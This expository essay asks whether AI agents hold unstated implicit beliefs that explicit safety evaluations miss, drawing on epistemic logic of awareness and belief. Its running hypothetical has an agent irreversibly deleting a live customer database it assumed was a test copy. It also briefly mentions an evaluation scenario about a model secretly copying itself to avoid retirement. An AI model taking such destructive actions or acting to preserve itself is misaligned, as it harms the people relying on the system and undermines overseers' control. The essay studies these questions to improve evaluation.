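# Whether AI systems hold implicit beliefs that explicit evaluations fail to detect

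## Beliefs, AI agents and the evaluations that question them

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out tasks by acting on its surroundings, for instance by opening files, running commands or sending messages, with little or no human oversight. It can act as if something were true without having stated it or considered that it might be false, which in ordinary speech is an implicit belief. Developers test their systems before and after release, often by asking them questions or reading the reasoning they write out. Such tests could miss a belief that the system never puts into words. Whether AI systems really hold implicit beliefs, and whether the tests miss them, are open questions that involve logic, philosophy and experimental work.

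In a hypothetical case, a small company gives an agent access to its servers, and an employee tells it to "clear out the old records". The agent finds a customer database in a folder where everything else is test material, assumes it is a test copy, and deletes the entries more than seven years old. The database is in fact live, and the company's shop runs on it. The agent's written reasoning deals only with which records count as old and never mentions the assumption that the database is a test copy. If someone had asked the agent the day before whether it would ever delete live data without checking, it would have said no.

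In an invented case, the writer decides what mistake the agent made. People investigating a real deletion would have to work out what went wrong from the command, the text around it and perhaps some measurements from inside the system. The agent may have mistaken the database for a copy, disregarded a rule, or never connected the rule with what it was doing.

### What a language-model agent consists of

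The agent is built around a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to continue a piece of text. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *DUCTILE* (2026), a paper on using such agents in engineering, describes the cycle. The model processes all the text so far, called its context, computes the probability of each possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until it picks a token that marks the end.

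A model on its own only produces text. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), it becomes an agent when it runs in a loop, where the model plans and reasons, and a surrounding program, the harness, converts its output into actions and the results into new input. The actions go through tools, which are programs that the harness runs when the model requests them. In *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, Valente (2026) built a bare agent called Ark to show these parts, with a main loop of only 18 lines of code. Ark's model can list files, read a file, search for text, run a program's tests, or finish.

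In the database case, the loop might have run five or six times. At the start, the context held the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the employee's request. The model wrote a request to list the folders, and the harness ran it and added the listing to the context. The model then requested the structure of the database, then a count of entries by year. Finally, it wrote a command to delete every entry older than seven years, which the harness ran like any other. The sentence "this is a test copy" does not appear anywhere in this text, and none of the steps required it.

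The folder could have caused the mistake. Anthropic's engineering post *Effective context engineering for AI agents* gives an example of how agents infer a file's purpose from its location. The name test_utils.py suggests one purpose in a folder of tests and another in a folder of core program code. People use file names and timestamps in much the same way, which saves a lot of questions. But a folder full of test material can also lead the agent to treat the database as a test database without the question coming up at any step.

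Another possible source is forgetting, or something like it, since a model may act without seeing information that came up earlier in the task. A language model keeps nothing between calls, so the harness has to rebuild the context, which has limited room, for every request. Ark sends the results of the four most recent steps, along with a summary of which files the agent has read and which searches it has made. Suppose the agent read the note "customer database live since March" in step two. By step seven, an agent built like Ark would still have a record of having read the note, but not its contents. Larger agents often have the model summarise a long history and continue from the summary, and Anthropic warns that an overly aggressive summary can lose details that only later turn out to matter.

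Developers can write precautions into the system prompt. Ark's grew from 13 lines to 33 as Valente worked on it, and one addition forbids the model to edit a file it has not read in the current run, something it had occasionally done. A developer could just as easily add a line telling the agent to confirm that a database is not live, but would have to think of that precaution first.

Many models also write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. In Ark it is a short field headed "Thought" that comes before each action. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "reasoning system" for a system that generates such steps before its final output. The model produces its chain of thought token by token, like any other text. The chain of thought then becomes part of the context for whatever follows,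 so it can influence the action, but it may leave out other things that influenced the action.

A language model is a neural network, a set of nodes arranged in layers. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between the nodes, which are called weights. When the network processes a text, each layer computes new numbers, called activations, from those of the layer before, and the final layer produces the probabilities for the next token. The weights stay the same from one request to the next, while the activations change with the text. If the test files in the folder affected what the model wrote, they did so through the activations, whether or not the chain of thought mentioned them.

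### Asking, watching and measuring

An evaluation gives a system an input and scores the result. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the usual terms. A task is a single test with defined inputs and a success criterion. Each attempt at a task is a trial, and evaluators run several because a model's output varies between runs. A grader does the scoring and can be code, another language model working from a list of criteria, or a person. The transcript is the complete record of a trial, including the reasoning and tool calls. The outcome is the state of the environment at the end of the trial. Evaluating an agent always means evaluating the model and harness together.

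Safety evaluations apply this procedure to possible harm. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) distinguishes what a system can do from what it tends to do. The database case concerns a tendency, since the agent clearly can delete records. To test for it, an evaluator might set up a sandbox, a closed-off environment in which the agent can do no real damage. The sandbox would contain a database that looks like a test copy but that a quick check would identify as live. The evaluator would then give the agent the instruction about old records and repeat the test, say, twenty times.

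The simplest way to evaluate a system is to ask it questions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young describe a large family of tests that work like questionnaires. The model gets a short description of a hypothetical scenario, often with a fixed set of answers, and gives a single reply. In one of their examples, the model has to imagine itself as a babysitter and choose between exposing the child to a potentially lethal situation and keeping the child safe and entertained. The question about live data is the same kind of test. An evaluator can also ask the system afterwards why the records are gone. Reading the chain of thought is a form of asking too, because the evaluator still relies on what the system puts into words.

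An evaluator can instead look at what the system does. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that finishes by saying the flight is booked. The outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. In the deletion test, a grader that checks outcomes would count the records left at the end and ignore what the agent wrote about them.

The remaining option is to measure the model's activations. Researchers often use a probe, a small classifier trained to read one piece of information from those activations. For the database agent, they would check whether the activations indicate that the database is live or that it is a copy when the model writes the delete command.

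An explicit evaluation judges a system only by what it says, either in answers to questions or in its written reasoning. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young instead group answers and actions together as behaviour and contrast both with the system's internals. That is reasonable, since an answer is also an output, but separating what a system says from what it does is more useful for beliefs that are never put into words. A single trial can be evaluated both ways. A grader might read the reasoning in the transcript, which is an explicit evaluation, or inspect the database afterwards to see what the system did.

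Asking an agent "would you ever delete live data without checking?" also raises a possibility that the agent never considered while it was working. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young illustrate this gap with a hypothetical question that tells a model, in a few lines, that its company will retire it tomorrow and that it has the opportunity to copy itself in secret, then asks whether it would. Beside this they print what an agent in that position might really receive: chat messages about lunch, a cheerful email announcing a new model version, a fire safety policy, and a file on how to install updates. None of this material explicitly states the threat or the opportunity, so the agent would have to infer both.

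Similarly, when the agent answers no to the question about live data, its answer is about a situation in which it knows the data is live. The answer could be accurate and still have no bearing on what happened to the customer records. Experiments are needed to determine how often agents' answers and actions differ.

### Belief as what holds in every open situation

Philosophers generally accept that an agent can believe something it has never thought about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) explains belief as the attitude of taking something to be the case, which need not involve actively reflecting on it. One of its examples is the belief that a coffee mug is on the desk.

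Philosophers disagree about what such a belief consists in. Representationalists hold that the believer has a stored representation of the fact, ready for use in reasoning. Dispositionalists hold that believing something is being disposed to act as though it is true, whatever goes on inside. In the database agent, a representationalist would look for something in the network that stands for "test copy", and a dispositionalist would look for a pattern in how the agent treats different databases. Both views tie belief closely to action. According to *Belief* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a belief typically leads people to behave in ways that would tend to satisfy their desires if the belief were true. The agent's deletion fits this description, because if the database had been a copy, deleting the entries would have been a harmless way to do what the employee asked.

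Logicians have an account of belief that does not require choosing between these views. *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues, 2015) traces it to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka. An agent's information usually leaves several different situations possible, and the agent believes a claim if it is true in all of them.

In one example, Alice and Bob have agreed to meet at a coffeehouse at noon for a job interview, and the traffic is unpredictable. By 11:50, each can tell whether they will be on time, but not whether the other will. If Alice will be on time, she considers two situations possible, one in which Bob is also on time and one in which he is late. She is on time in both, so she believes that she will be on time. Bob is on time in only one, so she has no belief either way about whether he will be.

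On this picture, a belief is false when the real situation is not among those the agent leaves open. The agent went wrong with the customer records because it left open only situations in which the database was a test copy, and the real situation was not one of them.

On this account, an agent can believe something without having thought about it. Alice believes that the coffeehouse has a floor because it has one in every situation she leaves open, although the question has surely never crossed her mind. Logicians call belief in this broad sense implicit belief. They reserve "explicit belief" for cases where the agent is also aware of the proposition, which means that the agent is considering it and doesn't require consciousness. The account also doesn't distinguish between reasons for leaving a situation out. Alice leaves out the situations in which she is late because she can see how far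 she still has to go, while the database agent left out the live database because it never considered that possibility.

### The questions to answer

Describing Alice this way is easy because everyone agrees that she has beliefs, but it is disputed whether AI systems do. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) describes how researchers in several fields, from computer science to philosophy, disagree about whether we are entitled to ascribe beliefs, desires or goals to language models at all. If not, then "it took the database for a test copy" is a figure of speech, and it would be more accurate to say that a delete command was a likely continuation of the context.

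Even if AI systems do have such beliefs, the beliefs may not cause unintended actions. The agent could have considered that the database might be live and judged the risk small. Or it could have given the instruction to clear things out so much weight that it would have written the same command even with a notice reading "live" in its context. These explanations call for different remedies, and telling them apart requires testing whether the agent acts differently once the possibility of a live database has been raised.

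We can ask whether tests can find such beliefs before they do damage without first answering the other questions. Sandbox trials could show that an agent deletes live data without showing that it believes anything, and that might be enough for a developer. But to design this trial, the developer must already have thought of live databases that look like copies, and nobody has a list of everything an agent might take for granted.

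## Implicit belief, explicit belief and awareness in epistemic logic

If an agent believes whatever is true in every situation it leaves open, it also believes everything that follows from its beliefs. Suppose Alice believes that the coffeehouse opens at eleven, and that if it opens at eleven it will be open at noon. Both claims are true in every situation she leaves open, so the coffeehouse is open at noon in all of them, and she believes that too. She also believes conclusions that take a thousand steps to derive from her beliefs, and every logical truth, however complicated, because logical truths hold in every situation. As Halpern and Rêgo note in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness* (2018), Hintikka first observed this problem and named it logical omniscience.

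No person or computer believes everything that follows from its beliefs. If one did, accepting the axioms of arithmetic would mean already believing every theorem that follows from them. In *Belief, awareness, and limited reasoning*, Fagin and Halpern (1988) stressed that this limitation has several sources. An agent may run out of time before it reaches a conclusion, or it may never have thought about the subject.

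Levesque (1984), in *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, dealt with the problem by separating two kinds of belief. An agent explicitly believes a sentence if it actively holds it to be true, and implicitly believes whatever follows from its explicit beliefs. A baker who explicitly believes that she sold 17 loaves in the morning and 26 in the afternoon implicitly believes that she sold 43, whether or not she has done the sum. Omniscience is harmless for implicit belief, which only describes what the agent's beliefs imply. Explicit belief needs its own logic, and Levesque wanted one suited to computer programs that store facts and reason from them.

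### The logic of general awareness

Fagin and Halpern kept Hintikka's account for implicit belief and added a record of what the agent is aware of. Halpern and Rêgo set out the resulting models, which have four parts when there is a single agent:

- a set of states, which are the different ways things could be
- a valuation, which fixes the atomic propositions that are true at each state (an atomic proposition, such as "this is a test copy", has no smaller sentences as parts)
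- an accessibility relation, which fixes the states that the agent considers possible at each state
- an awareness function, which gives each state a set of sentences, namely those the agent is aware of there.

The truth of any sentence at a state then depends on the following clauses, in which *φ* and *ψ* stand for any sentences:

- An atomic proposition is true at a state if the valuation makes it true there.
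- *¬φ* ("not *φ*") is true at a state if *φ* is not true there.
- *φ ∧ ψ* ("*φ* and *ψ*") is true at a state if both *φ* and *ψ* are true there.
- *Bφ* ("the agent implicitly believes *φ*") is true at a state if *φ* is true at every state accessible from it.
- *Aφ* ("the agent is aware of *φ*") is true at a state if *φ* is in the awareness set for that state.
- *Xφ* ("the agent explicitly believes *φ*") is true at a state if *Bφ* and *Aφ* are both true there.

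It follows from the last clause that an agent implicitly believes everything it explicitly believes, and that the reverse can fail.

Unlike the other clauses, the clause for awareness depends only on whether a sentence belongs to a given set, not on where the sentence is true. An agent can therefore be aware of *p* but not of *¬¬p*, even though the two are true at exactly the same states. Being aware of a sentence also involves no opinion about it, since an agent can be aware of something it firmly disbelieves.

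Halpern and Rêgo write about knowledge. Models of knowledge usually make every state accessible from itself, so whatever the agent knows is true. Models of belief drop that requirement because beliefs can be false. They usually require instead that at least one state is accessible from each state, which stops the agent from implicitly believing a contradiction. Two other common conditions make the agent right about its own implicit beliefs: if it believes *p*, it believes that it does, and if it does not believe *p*, it believes that it does not.

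### The database case in two states

A two-state model can represent the agent that deleted live customer records. Let *p* be "this database is a test copy" and *q* be "the selected entries are more than seven years old". The database is live in state L, the actual state, and a test copy in state C.

| State | *p* | *q* | States the agent considers possible | Sentences it is aware of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
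| L (actual) | false | true | C | *q* |
| C | true | true | C | *q* |

The only state accessible from L is C, where *p* is true, so at L the agent implicitly believes that the database is a test copy. This belief is false because *p* is false at L. The agent is not aware of *p*, so it believes *p* only implicitly. It does explicitly believe *q*, which matches its written reasoning about which records count as old.

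The logic does not guarantee that this model is right. If L were accessible as well, the agent would have no belief either way about *p* and would still be unaware of it. It might write the same delete command because it never considered whether *p* is true. An investigator cannot tell from the command alone which model to use.

Suppose someone now asks the agent whether the database is a test copy, and the question adds *p* to its awareness set without changing which states are accessible. The agent then explicitly believes *p* and will sincerely but wrongly answer yes. Tikitu de Jager objects to this treatment because merely mentioning an alternative can make someone give up such a belief.

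The logic also allows an agent to explicitly believe two things without explicitly believing their conjunction. In a different version of the case, the agent reads early on that the database called "customers" is live, and later establishes that its command will delete entries from "customers". Both sentences are true at every accessible state and both are in the agent's awareness set, but their conjunction is not in that set. The agent therefore explicitly believes each sentence but only implicitly believes the conjunction. It also implicitly believes that its command will delete live data, since this follows from the two sentences. In the two-state model it implicitly believes the opposite, although the records disappear in both versions.

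### What belongs in the awareness set

The awareness set can contain any sentences whatever, so the logic fits several ideas of awareness. Elliott (2018), in *Unawareness and Implicit Belief*, found four of them in Fagin and Halpern's paper:

- being able to entertain a possibility at all
- consciously attending to it
- having considered it in one's reasoning
- being able to derive the proposition within a given time.

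The choice affects whether the database agent's belief counts as explicit. A language model that can write competently about live databases and test copies can presumably entertain the possibility that a database is a copy. If that is enough for awareness, the agent in the two-state model is aware of *p*, and its belief is explicit. The belief remains purely implicit only if awareness requires something more, such as having considered the possibility while working on the task. Identifying what could serve as the awareness set inside a neural network is a separate problem.

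Logicians often restrict the awareness set to suit the idea they have in mind. They may require that an agent aware of two sentences is also aware of their conjunction, which would rule out the second version of the database case. They may require that an agent aware of a sentence is also aware of its negation, or of all the smaller sentences it contains. Another common condition is that an agent knows what it is aware of, which means its awareness set is the same at every state it considers possible.

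The most important restriction in applications is that awareness is generated by atomic propositions, meaning that an agent is aware of a sentence exactly when it is aware of every atomic proposition in it. A list of atomic propositions, in effect a vocabulary, therefore determines which sentences the agent is aware of. For example, an agent aware of "this is a test copy" is also aware of "this is not a test copy".

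This restriction is simple to work with, but it brings back much of the omniscience that the logic was meant to avoid. Giordani, in *A suitable semantics for implicit and explicit belief*, points out that this happens as long as agents are aware of the parts of every sentence they are aware of. Suppose an agent explicitly believes *p* and "if *p* then *q*". It implicitly believes *q* because *q* follows, and it is aware of *q* because *q* is part of a sentence it is aware of, so it explicitly believes *q*. Such an agent draws every conclusion it has the vocabulary to state. In Belardinelli and Schipper (2024), *Implicit Knowledge in Unawareness Structures*, an economist in an imaginary conversation describes this kind of unawareness as bounded perception rather than bounded rationality. A logic with this kind of unawareness can represent an agent to which the question of live data never occurred,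 but not one that had both facts and failed to combine them.

With awareness of this kind, an agent also cannot know that it is unaware of a particular fact, because it would have to be aware of the fact to know this. Yet people often know that there are things they have not thought of. In Halpern and Rêgo's example, a family doctor refers a patient to an oncologist. The doctor knows there are things that could help the patient that the oncologist is aware of and she is not, but she could not name one. Halpern and Rêgo extended the logic with the expression "there is a sentence such that", so that an agent can explicitly know that there is a sentence it is unaware of without knowing which one. Such a belief could give a software agent a reason to check before deleting anything, even if it never thought of live data in particular.

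### Objections to defining explicit belief through awareness

Giordani argues that awareness and implicit belief together are not enough for explicit belief. Suppose a mathematician accepts the axioms of arithmetic and is trying to work out whether a sentence follows from them. If it does, she implicitly believes it, and she is also aware of it. By Fagin and Halpern's definition she then explicitly believes it, even though she is still uncertain. Giordani gives a related example about the logician Gottlob Frege, who accepted a basic law that turned out to be contradictory. In models where agents cannot implicitly believe a contradiction, they cannot explicitly believe one either, so Frege could never have believed his own law.

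Kubono and Tojo (2025), in *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability in a Logic of Awareness*, raise a similar problem for knowledge. In their example, two students must say in an exam whether an angle in a diagram is 30 degrees. Both have learned all the theorems they need, but one does not have the exterior angle theorem in mind and gets stuck halfway through the proof. The answer follows from what she implicitly knows, and the exam question has made her aware of it, so by the usual definition she explicitly knows it. Kubono and Tojo instead treat situations as indistinguishable to an agent if they differ only in matters she is unaware of. She explicitly knows something only if it also holds in the further situations she cannot rule out because of her unawareness. The stuck student cannot rule out that the angle has a different size, so she does not explicitly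 know the answer.

Asking the database agent whether it was working on a copy would make it aware of *p*, but these examples suggest that it might then doubt *p* instead of explicitly believing it.

Giordani also objects that implicit beliefs in Fagin and Halpern's logic need not be related to explicit ones. If an atomic proposition is not in the awareness set, a modeller can make the agent implicitly believe it regardless of what else the agent believes. The two-state model does this, since the age of the entries does not imply that the database is a copy. This should be unacceptable to anyone who, like Levesque, thinks of implicit beliefs as consequences of explicit ones. It is useful for modelling unexamined premises, though, because a premise that an agent never considered may not follow from anything it did consider. The danger is that an investigator can attribute almost any implicit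 belief to an agent without explaining where it came from.

### Starting from explicit beliefs

In Giordani's alternative, an agent's explicit beliefs are a stock of sentences it holds to be true, and its implicit beliefs are whatever follows from them. An agent is aware of a sentence if it believes the sentence, disbelieves it, or explicitly believes that its stock contains neither the sentence nor its negation. The mathematician meets the last condition, so she is aware of the theorem, which she believes implicitly but not explicitly.

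In *Rethinking Epistemic Logic with Belief Bases*, Lorini (2018) develops the same idea for several agents. Each agent has a belief base, a set of sentences that need not include their own consequences, and explicitly believes exactly what is in it. An agent can therefore explicitly believe two sentences without explicitly believing their conjunction. The agent considers a state possible if everything in its base is true there. It implicitly believes whatever is true in all of these states that are consistent with the common ground, the information that all the agents share and use to draw conclusions. In Lorini's example, two agents each have *p* in their base, and "if *p* then *q*" is common ground, so both implicitly believe *q* although it is in neither base.

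Lorini objects that the usual models do not explain where the accessible states come from. In the two-state model we stipulated that the agent considered only C possible, but with a belief base we would have to give grounds for this. Suppose the base contains "this database is in the test folder", and the common ground contains "everything in the test folder is a copy". The agent then implicitly believes that the database is a copy. If we remove the rule from the common ground, states in which the database is live become possible again and the belief disappears. An investigator who uses a belief base has to commit to a particular explanation, in this case the folder, which a test could confirm or refute.

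In *A Computationally Grounded Logic of Awareness*, Lorini and Song also derive awareness from the base. An agent is aware of an atomic proposition if that proposition occurs anywhere in the base. "This is a test copy" does not occur in the base just described, so the agent is unaware of it and the belief is purely implicit. If the base contained the rule about the folder, and the rule mentioned this database being a copy, the agent would be aware of that possibility even if it never drew the conclusion. Although Lorini's models start from explicit beliefs, he shows how to translate his logic into Fagin and Halpern's older one.

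### Unawareness without sentences

Economists usually describe knowledge without using sentences at all. In their state-space models, a proposition is an event, the set of states in which it is true, and an agent knows an event if it contains every state the agent considers possible. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, argued that these models leave no room for unawareness. They relied on three conditions that seem reasonable:

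- *Plausibility*: an agent that is unaware of an event does not know it, and does not know that it does not know it.
- *KU introspection*: an agent never knows that it is unaware of a particular event.
- *AU reflection*: an agent that is unaware of an event is also unaware that it is unaware of it.

Standard models add a fourth condition, necessitation, under which the agent always knows the event containing every state. For example, the agent always knows that it will either rain or not, since this is true in every state.

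The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an agent is unaware of some event, say that the database is live. By AU reflection, it is also unaware that it is unaware of the event. Applying plausibility to this second unawareness, the agent does not know that it does not know that it is unaware of the event. But by KU introspection, the agent never knows that it is unaware of the event, so "the agent does not know that it is unaware of the event" is true in every state. The agent therefore fails to know an event that contains every state, which contradicts necessitation. Hence no agent is unaware of anything.

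Dropping necessitation alone does not help much. Elliott shows that if agents still know everything entailed by what they know, an agent unaware of even one event knows nothing.

The proof depends on treating all propositions that are true in every state as the same proposition. Fagin and Halpern's logic avoids the problem because it applies awareness to sentences rather than to propositions. "The agent does not know that it is unaware of the live database" may be true in every state, but it mentions the live database, so an agent that has never thought of live databases need not be aware of it.

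Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, kept working with events by replacing the single state space with a lattice, a collection of spaces ordered by how much they can express. For the database, a simple space might distinguish only old entries from recent ones. A richer space would divide each of those states in two, according to whether the database is live or a copy. Each state in the richer space corresponds to the state in the simpler space that omits this detail. An agent can be in a state of the richer space while considering only states in the simpler one possible. It is then unaware of anything that only the richer space can express.

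"The database is live or it is not" now holds throughout the richer space but has no counterpart in the simpler one, so it is a different event from "the entries are old or they are not". The impossibility proof fails because the agent's ignorance of its own unawareness is now the event containing only the states that can express whether the database is live, rather than every state. Knowing that event amounts to being aware of the question, so an unaware agent can fail to know it without contradiction. An agent confined to the simpler space also has no explicit view, right or wrong, about whether the database is a copy.

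Other replies keep the single state space and question the conditions. Elliott argues that KU introspection is implausible for belief, even though it may hold for knowledge. In one of his examples, philosophers and psychologists persuade a man called Iggy that beliefs and awareness do not exist. Iggy has thought about this theory for a long time, so he is aware of propositions about it. He believes that he is not, which is an ordinary false belief.

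Elliott is more cautious about AU reflection. He imagines an alien who truthfully tells Iggy, in a language Iggy does not know, that Iggy is unaware of the proposition that a certain alien fruit is poisonous. Iggy can think of this claim as "whatever the alien just said", which may let him think about his own unawareness without being able to think about the fruit. But he could probably also think "the fruit the alien mentioned is poisonous", and on some theories of what thoughts are about, that would make him aware of the proposition. Elliott concludes that defenders of state-space models can reject at least one of the conditions and perhaps all three, depending on which theory they hold.

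Fritz and Lederman (2016), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)*, deny that Dekel and colleagues proved their general claim. They distinguish three notions of awareness and argue that standard models may be inadequate for one of them, but that there is no reason to think so of the other two. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, replaces necessitation with a revised version that allows for unawareness. Given these responses, the 1998 result is best read as a proof that certain conditions cannot hold together, rather than as a proof that agents are aware of everything.

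### Which beliefs count as implicit

Elliott distinguishes two meanings of implicit belief that the rest of the literature tends to conflate. Iggy, who lives in an isolated community, has a mental map of Australia with Sydney on the southeast coast but no symbol for kangaroos. His map implies that either Sydney is on the southeast coast or there are kangaroos in the far north. Iggy implicitly believes this in a broad sense but not in a narrow one, because he has no means of thinking about kangaroos and could never use the information. Elliott prefers the narrow sense, partly because it makes sense to criticise people for failing to act on what they believe in that sense, but not for ignoring distinctions they cannot represent.

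Belardinelli and Schipper add implicit knowledge to lattice models, which originally contained only explicit knowledge. They give each agent a second set of possible situations, described in the same vocabulary as the agent's actual state, including details the agent is unaware of. In their extended abstract of the same paper (2023), they require the actual state to be one of these situations, so implicit knowledge is always true.

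The accounts therefore disagree about the database agent. In the table, the agent acts as if the live database were a copy, but nothing it explicitly believes implies that the database is a copy.

| Account | What is implicit | Is "this is a test copy" implicit? |
|---|---|---|
| Fagin and Halpern | Whatever is true in every state the agent considers possible | Yes, if it considers only copies possible |
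| Levesque | Whatever follows from what it believes | No |
| Giordani | Whatever follows from its explicit beliefs | No |
| Lorini | Whatever follows from its belief base and the common ground | Only if the common ground supplies the missing link |
| Elliott, narrow sense | Whatever follows from its explicit beliefs and it is able to entertain | No |
| Belardinelli and Schipper | Whatever is true in all of its second set of situations | No, because it is false |

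Of the accounts in the table, only Fagin and Halpern's lets the agent take something for granted without a supporting premise. This makes it the natural choice for describing unexamined assumptions, but it also means that evidence for the belief has to come from outside the logic.

Belardinelli and Schipper discuss whether such evidence is possible in an imaginary dinner conversation between researchers from different fields. A computer scientist explains that purely implicit knowledge is what a system would know if it were aware of the matter. An economist doubts that this makes sense, because becoming aware of something might change what the system knows. The economist also points out that the obvious test, making the system aware of a proposition and asking about it, would test explicit knowledge and destroy the implicit knowledge it was supposed to measure. Implicit knowledge may not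 have been meant to be tested by questioning. Belardinelli and Schipper quote an earlier paper by Fagin, Halpern and Moshe Vardi, in which this kind of knowledge is a tool for the designer who reasons about a system, and the system cannot answer questions from it.

The economist suggests observing choices instead. An experimenter offers contracts that differ only in what happens if a certain event occurs, and others that differ only in what happens if it does not. If neither difference ever affects the agent's choice, the economist concludes that the agent is unaware of the event. The computer scientist replies that this seems to assume that implicit knowledge cannot influence choices.

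Suppose the database agent can choose between two commands, one that works better on copies and one that works better on live databases. If it considers only copies possible, it may well choose the command that works better on copies, even though it never asked itself whether this database is a copy. By the economist's criterion, it would not count as unaware. An agent that had considered the question and firmly decided that the database was a copy would make the same choice, so the experiment could reveal the belief but not whether it was implicit or explicit.

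## Beliefs held because no alternative was considered

The database agent may have firmly decided that it was working on a copy, or it may never have considered the question. In Fagin and Halpern's logic, the agent holds the same belief in both cases and keeps it after thinking about it. The cases differ only in what the agent is aware of. De Jager (2009) argued in *Now that you mention it, I wonder* that many beliefs do not survive being thought about. He used the word "assumption" for a belief that an agent holds because it is unaware of the alternatives, rather than because it has evidence against them. This is narrower than the everyday meaning. Someone who says that they don't know whether a shop will be open tomorrow but assume it will has considered both possibilities, so in de Jager's sense they have an ordinary belief.

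### Walt's interview and Walt's keys

De Jager started from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's account of belief, which works like Hintikka's but uses possible worlds instead of situations. A possible world settles every detail, which is far more than anyone can keep in mind, so Stalnaker proposed that a believer groups together worlds whose differences he ignores. Seth Yalcin later developed this idea. He separated beliefs that use only the distinctions a believer makes from beliefs that need finer ones, and called the second kind implicit.

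De Jager thought that lumping worlds together could not explain every case of unawareness, and he gave the example of a man called Walt, who gets up at eleven on a Saturday with a hangover. His friend Pat asks how his interview went, and Walt realises that he is already half an hour late for it. Walt had been behaving as if he had nothing to do that morning, and he drops this belief as soon as Pat speaks.

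Walt reschedules the interview but cannot find his keys. He checks his pocket, the nail behind the door and the spot beside the phone three times each. Pat asks whether he left them in the car. He slaps his forehead and runs out to look, but they are not there. Pat finds them in the dishwasher that afternoon.

De Jager asks how to describe Walt's view of the car before Pat mentions it. If Walt had thought the keys might be there, he would have gone to look. Perhaps he didn't distinguish worlds where the keys are in the car from worlds where they aren't. He might well ignore the exact angle at which they hang from the ignition, but de Jager finds it implausible that he would ignore whether they are in the car, because that matters so much to someone looking for keys. The remaining option is that Walt had ruled out the car. But he had also ruled out his pocket, and he treats the two differently: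 if Pat had asked about his pocket, he would have told her that he had already checked.

An agent can therefore leave out a possibility because evidence ruled it out, as with the pocket, or because the agent never considered it, as with the car. Stalnaker had noticed something similar in riddles, where people miss the answer because of propositions "taken for granted only because they are not noticed". He called both these and ordinary beliefs "presuppositions", whereas de Jager wanted to distinguish them.

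Pat's two questions also work differently. When she asks about the interview, she reminds Walt of something he already knew, which is enough to show him he was wrong. Her question about the car only mentions a possibility, without giving him any evidence that the keys are there. Walt had been right to exclude the car, but he now stops taking this for granted and has to go and look.

Giving up an assumption is also easier than giving up a belief based on evidence. If Walt found his keys in the pocket he had searched three times, he would have to work out how he had missed them. He has no evidence about the car to explain away.

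### The spaghetti harvest

In 1957 the BBC programme *Panorama* reported a bumper spaghetti harvest in Switzerland as an April Fools' joke. De Jager imagines a viewer called Vera who comes away believing that spaghetti grows on trees. It does not occur to her that the BBC might be joking. Three worlds are enough to show the problem:

| World | Is the BBC joking? | Does spaghetti grow on trees? | Vera's attitude before anyone mentions the date |
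|---|---|---|---|
| w0 | No | No | She excludes it because of the broadcast |
| w1 | No | Yes | She considers it possible |
| w2 (actual) | Yes | No | It has not occurred to her |

In the logic of general awareness, w1 is the only world accessible to Vera, and her awareness set contains the sentence about spaghetti but not the one about joking. She therefore explicitly believes that spaghetti grows on trees and implicitly believes that the BBC is not joking. This describes her well, but the model can represent only that w0 and w2 are inaccessible, not the reasons in the last column.

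Vera's reasons for excluding a possibility matter when someone reminds her of the date. If the reminder only adds the possibility of a joke to her awareness set, her implicit belief that the BBC is not joking becomes a firm, explicit one, and she goes on believing in spaghetti trees. A real viewer would start to wonder. A modeller could make w2, where the BBC is joking, accessible by hand, but nothing in the model explains why w2 should become accessible and w0, where there is neither a joke nor spaghetti trees, should not. Vera has a good reason to keep excluding w0, because she still remembers the broadcast, and if the BBC was reporting the truth, there must be spaghetti trees.

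De Jager solved this by adding a set of worlds that the agent has in mind. In one version of his account, the agent also has information that bears on worlds it has not thought of. It believes whatever is true in every world that it has in mind and that fits its information. Vera begins with w0 and w1 in mind. The broadcast fits w1 and w2, so only w1 meets both conditions, and she believes that spaghetti grows on trees. The reminder brings w2 to mind, so w2 now meets both conditions too. Since spaghetti grows on trees only in w1, she no longer has a belief either way, even though her information about spaghetti has not changed.

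Another version leaves open the agent's attitude to worlds it does not have in mind, so the agent has to form a view when they come up. The two versions lead to different predictions about the database agent. Suppose the agent has read a note saying that the customer database went live in March, but has not connected it with the deletion. In the first version, raising the question should lead the agent to conclude that the database is live, because this follows from information it already has. In the second, nobody can predict what it will conclude.

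The lattice models of Heifetz and colleagues have a different difficulty. Vera could overlook the question of jokes in such a model, but the states she considered would leave it open. She therefore could not take one answer for granted, which an assumption requires her to do.

### Where assumptions come from

We cannot work out what an agent assumes just from what it has not considered. De Jager gives the example of his office key. Every morning he assumes that it will open his door and not his colleagues' doors, normally without thinking about either. An investigator who knew only that he had not considered whether the key fits a given lock could not tell which answer he assumed.

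Some assumptions come from overlooking an object. Walt does not think of the car, so he looks for his keys as if the car were irrelevant. The database agent could similarly overlook the company's shop. It would then not consider what depends on the shop's records, and would act as if nothing depended on them.

Other such beliefs come from induction, the expectation that things will continue as they have. People assume that the building they are in is not on fire and that their employer did not go out of business overnight. De Jager notes that a single observation can be enough to create this expectation, and that people assume distant places and times are like their own, which is why foreign manners surprise inexperienced travellers. An agent that sees a folder full of test material and treats the next database in it as a test copy may be doing the same thing.

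An assumption can also start out as a well-supported belief. Someone checks a fact, stops thinking about it and eventually takes it for granted. The agent might have correctly established at the start of a long task that everything in the folder was a copy, before someone moved the customer database there. De Jager does not offer a theory of how assumptions form, so these origins are plausible but untested.

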